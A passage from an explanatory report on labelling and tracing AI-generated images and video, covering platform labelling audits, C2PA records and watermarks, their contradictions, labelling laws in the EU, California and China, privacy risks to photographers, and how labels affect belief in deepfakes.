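| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 AI images and videos on five platforms | From 14% (images on Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 of their own uploads on four platforms | 61% |
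| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes that other people had posted | 33% |

Labelling seems to be improving, although the audits used different files. In March, Instagram labelled 15 of the 105 images that Indicator had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with tools from the same three companies.

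The last row is the most worrying because it covers content that people actually saw. The deepfakes in the study had a median of 160,000 views. The sample was only 43 posts, so the true share with labels could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%.

Some failures happen because companies use different formats. Meta AI marked its images with an older kind of metadata from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images in the March audit, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

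### Recovering a lost record

A watermark can help people recover an image's signed metadata after it has been lost. Before releasing an image, the AI company stores a copy of the metadata in an online repository and hides the copy's identification number in the watermark. Someone who checks a screenshot of a fake flood, for example, can then read the number and look up the copy.

The recovered record is weaker evidence than one still attached, because the screenshot's hash doesn't match the original's. The viewer can find out where the picture came from but not whether someone has changed it since.

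Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints (which identify a picture by its general appearance) in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file was the one the company had signed, and all 20 required a matching hash. They suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Such a tool would show nothing for the screenshot, even though the watermark correctly identifies it as AI-made. It would be more helpful to say that an AI generator made an earlier version and that any later changes are unknown.

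### When the record and the watermark disagree

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a picture can have both a valid signed record that mentions only human editing and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made, with each passing its own check. The C2PA standard allows this because it doesn't require a signer to declare that AI made the picture. It could also happen by accident if someone opens an AI-made picture in an editing program that doesn't look for watermarks.

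Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site run by Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, displayed one such picture as human-edited, with no mention of AI. Nemecek and colleagues then tried a joint check, which flags an image if its watermark indicates AI but its valid record does not. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, partly because the watermark was very robust and the same team made and checked the images. The check is easy to add, but the researchers knew of no system in use that had one.

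When a file's signed metadata and watermark disagree, that alone doesn't show which is wrong. The metadata may be incomplete, or someone may have put a forged watermark on a real photograph. Viewing software should show both results without labelling either as correct.

Even accurate metadata can mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a real photograph of a flood, the new record correctly states that AI edited it. A platform that shows only an "AI" label makes the flood look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed, along with a small copy of the original where possible.

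### What the law requires

The EU, California and China all now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but their rules for platforms differ.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers | Mark output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that publish deepfakes, except for personal use | Visibly disclose that AI made or changed them | 2 August 2026 |
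| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a public detection tool | August 2026, postponed from January |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and show records of origin | January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add a record of origin | January 2028 |
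| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata, and check uploads for them | September 2025 |

EU providers that break the marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. A code of practice describes how companies can comply and includes standard icons for labels. However, Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label what their users post. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labels for deepfakes as one way to do so. The exception for personal use could also cover many people who post deepfakes.

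California's duty on platforms, which starts in January 2027, directly addresses the loss of records there. Young and colleagues warn that it could also lead platforms to show ordinary, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. The same law calls for AI providers to make disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, but no current method meets that standard against a skilled attacker.

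Public detection tools were still scarce in August 2026, when Indicator found them for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one.

### Whether adoption or technique is the larger problem

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Campaigns' uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to making deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

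The people who made these ads knew they had used AI and could have said so on the screen without better technology. They may have had a reason not to, since Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content labelled as AI-made.

The Singapore Consensus concludes that the largest barrier to tracing AI content is getting the methods standardised and built into applications. The September upload test supports this. Platforms left 23 of the 59 uploads unlabelled, but 18 of those had a machine-readable signal, and ten came from tools that attach a verifiable C2PA record. If platforms had acted on every signal, they would have labelled 54 of the 59 uploads, or 92%.

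The auditors, however, uploaded their files without trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the record or use a generator that never adds one, and wider adoption by platforms would not help in either case. The standard's design also makes adoption harder, because any change to the file breaks the hash, so every program that handles the file has to support the standard to keep the record valid.

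Poor adoption therefore seems to be the larger problem for ordinary AI content, while weak techniques seem to be the larger problem for deliberate deception. The 33% rate for real deepfakes doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each problem, because platforms strip most signals after upload and outsiders can't tell whether an unlabelled deepfake ever had one. Platforms could find out by saving the results of their upload checks. If most unlabelled deepfakes had a readable signal when they were uploaded, the Singapore Consensus would be right that adoption is the larger problem for harmful content too.

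### Photographers, sources and real evidence

Signed metadata that helps people trust a photograph can also endanger the person who took it. The time, the camera and the history of edits may help a government identify someone who filmed police violence, even if the metadata contains no name. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who traces one picture to the camera's owner can trace the rest.

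Microsoft has released a prototype that lets a viewer check that a picture is authentic while protecting the signer's identity. Looking up a lost record also raises a privacy problem, because the repository's operator may learn who is checking which picture. C2PA allows software to read the watermark on the user's own device and send only the identification number. This keeps the picture private, but the operator can still see which record someone asked for.

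Sources are often safest if they remove the record. But as records become more common, people may distrust anything without one. Young and colleagues warn that this could discredit footage of human rights abuses filmed by people who lack the right equipment. They also cite an account of protests in Iran, where suspicion of AI manipulation was enough to help those with the most to hide. Courts and newsrooms should treat a missing record as no evidence either way, and look at witnesses, location and other footage instead.

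Platforms can also wrongly label human work as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels.

### What labels do to belief

The studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review have mixed results. Labels can help people recognise AI content and reduce the effect of misinformation. But deepfake videos can still influence people who have seen a warning, and labels can make people doubt true claims presented with AI images. Labels can also make unlabelled misleading AI content more believable, because viewers may assume that a platform would have labelled it if it were fake.

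This last effect matters a great deal when most deepfakes have no label. Suppose a share s of deepfakes have labels, each label lowers belief in its deepfake by a, and the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled deepfake by b. Labels then reduce total belief in deepfakes only if

s × a > (1 − s) × b

Labelling some deepfakes may make people less likely to believe those ones but more likely to believe the ones without labels. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, labelling helps overall only if the average drop in belief for a labelled deepfake is more than twice the average rise for an unlabelled one. If they label 90%, it helps even when the rise is almost nine times the drop. Patchy labelling could therefore do more harm than no labelling, though nobody has measured the two effects well enough to know whether it does.

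### Testing recovery, keys and labels

To test how well lost records can be recovered, researchers could send thousands of marked files through screenshots, messaging apps and social platforms, and count how often a viewer finds the right record, the wrong one or none. The repository should be very large, especially for testing fingerprints, because false matches increase with the number of records. If a fingerprint has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly matching any given record, a search through 10 billion records will return about ten false matches for each new photograph. C2PA already recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, which would be slow and expensive at that scale.

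Authorised testers with stated budgets need to try to break the protections on signing keys. A company can guard a key in its data centre fairly well, but the owner of a camera or phone has physical access to the device and unlimited time to attack it. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't provide high confidence, and that cameras need secure enclaves, which are protected parts of the hardware that hold the key. C2PA now records a security level in each certificate, so testers could check whether higher levels cost more to break.

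Researchers should also measure how long viewers keep accepting a key after it is stolen. Revoking a stolen key can cast doubt on genuine photographs signed with it. A trusted time-stamp can show that a photograph existed before the theft, but a photographer without an internet connection may not be able to get one in time. Researchers need to find out how many genuine photographs would be left in doubt this way.

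Trials of labels should measure whether people believe the events shown, as well as whether they noticed the label. Researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with labels on none, a third or all of the deepfakes, and then ask about the labelled deepfakes, the unlabelled ones and real photographs. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 45% in the share who believe a deepfake. Another group could see labels that show which part of a picture AI changed. The trials should last for weeks, because people may learn to ignore labels or come to distrust every photograph without one.
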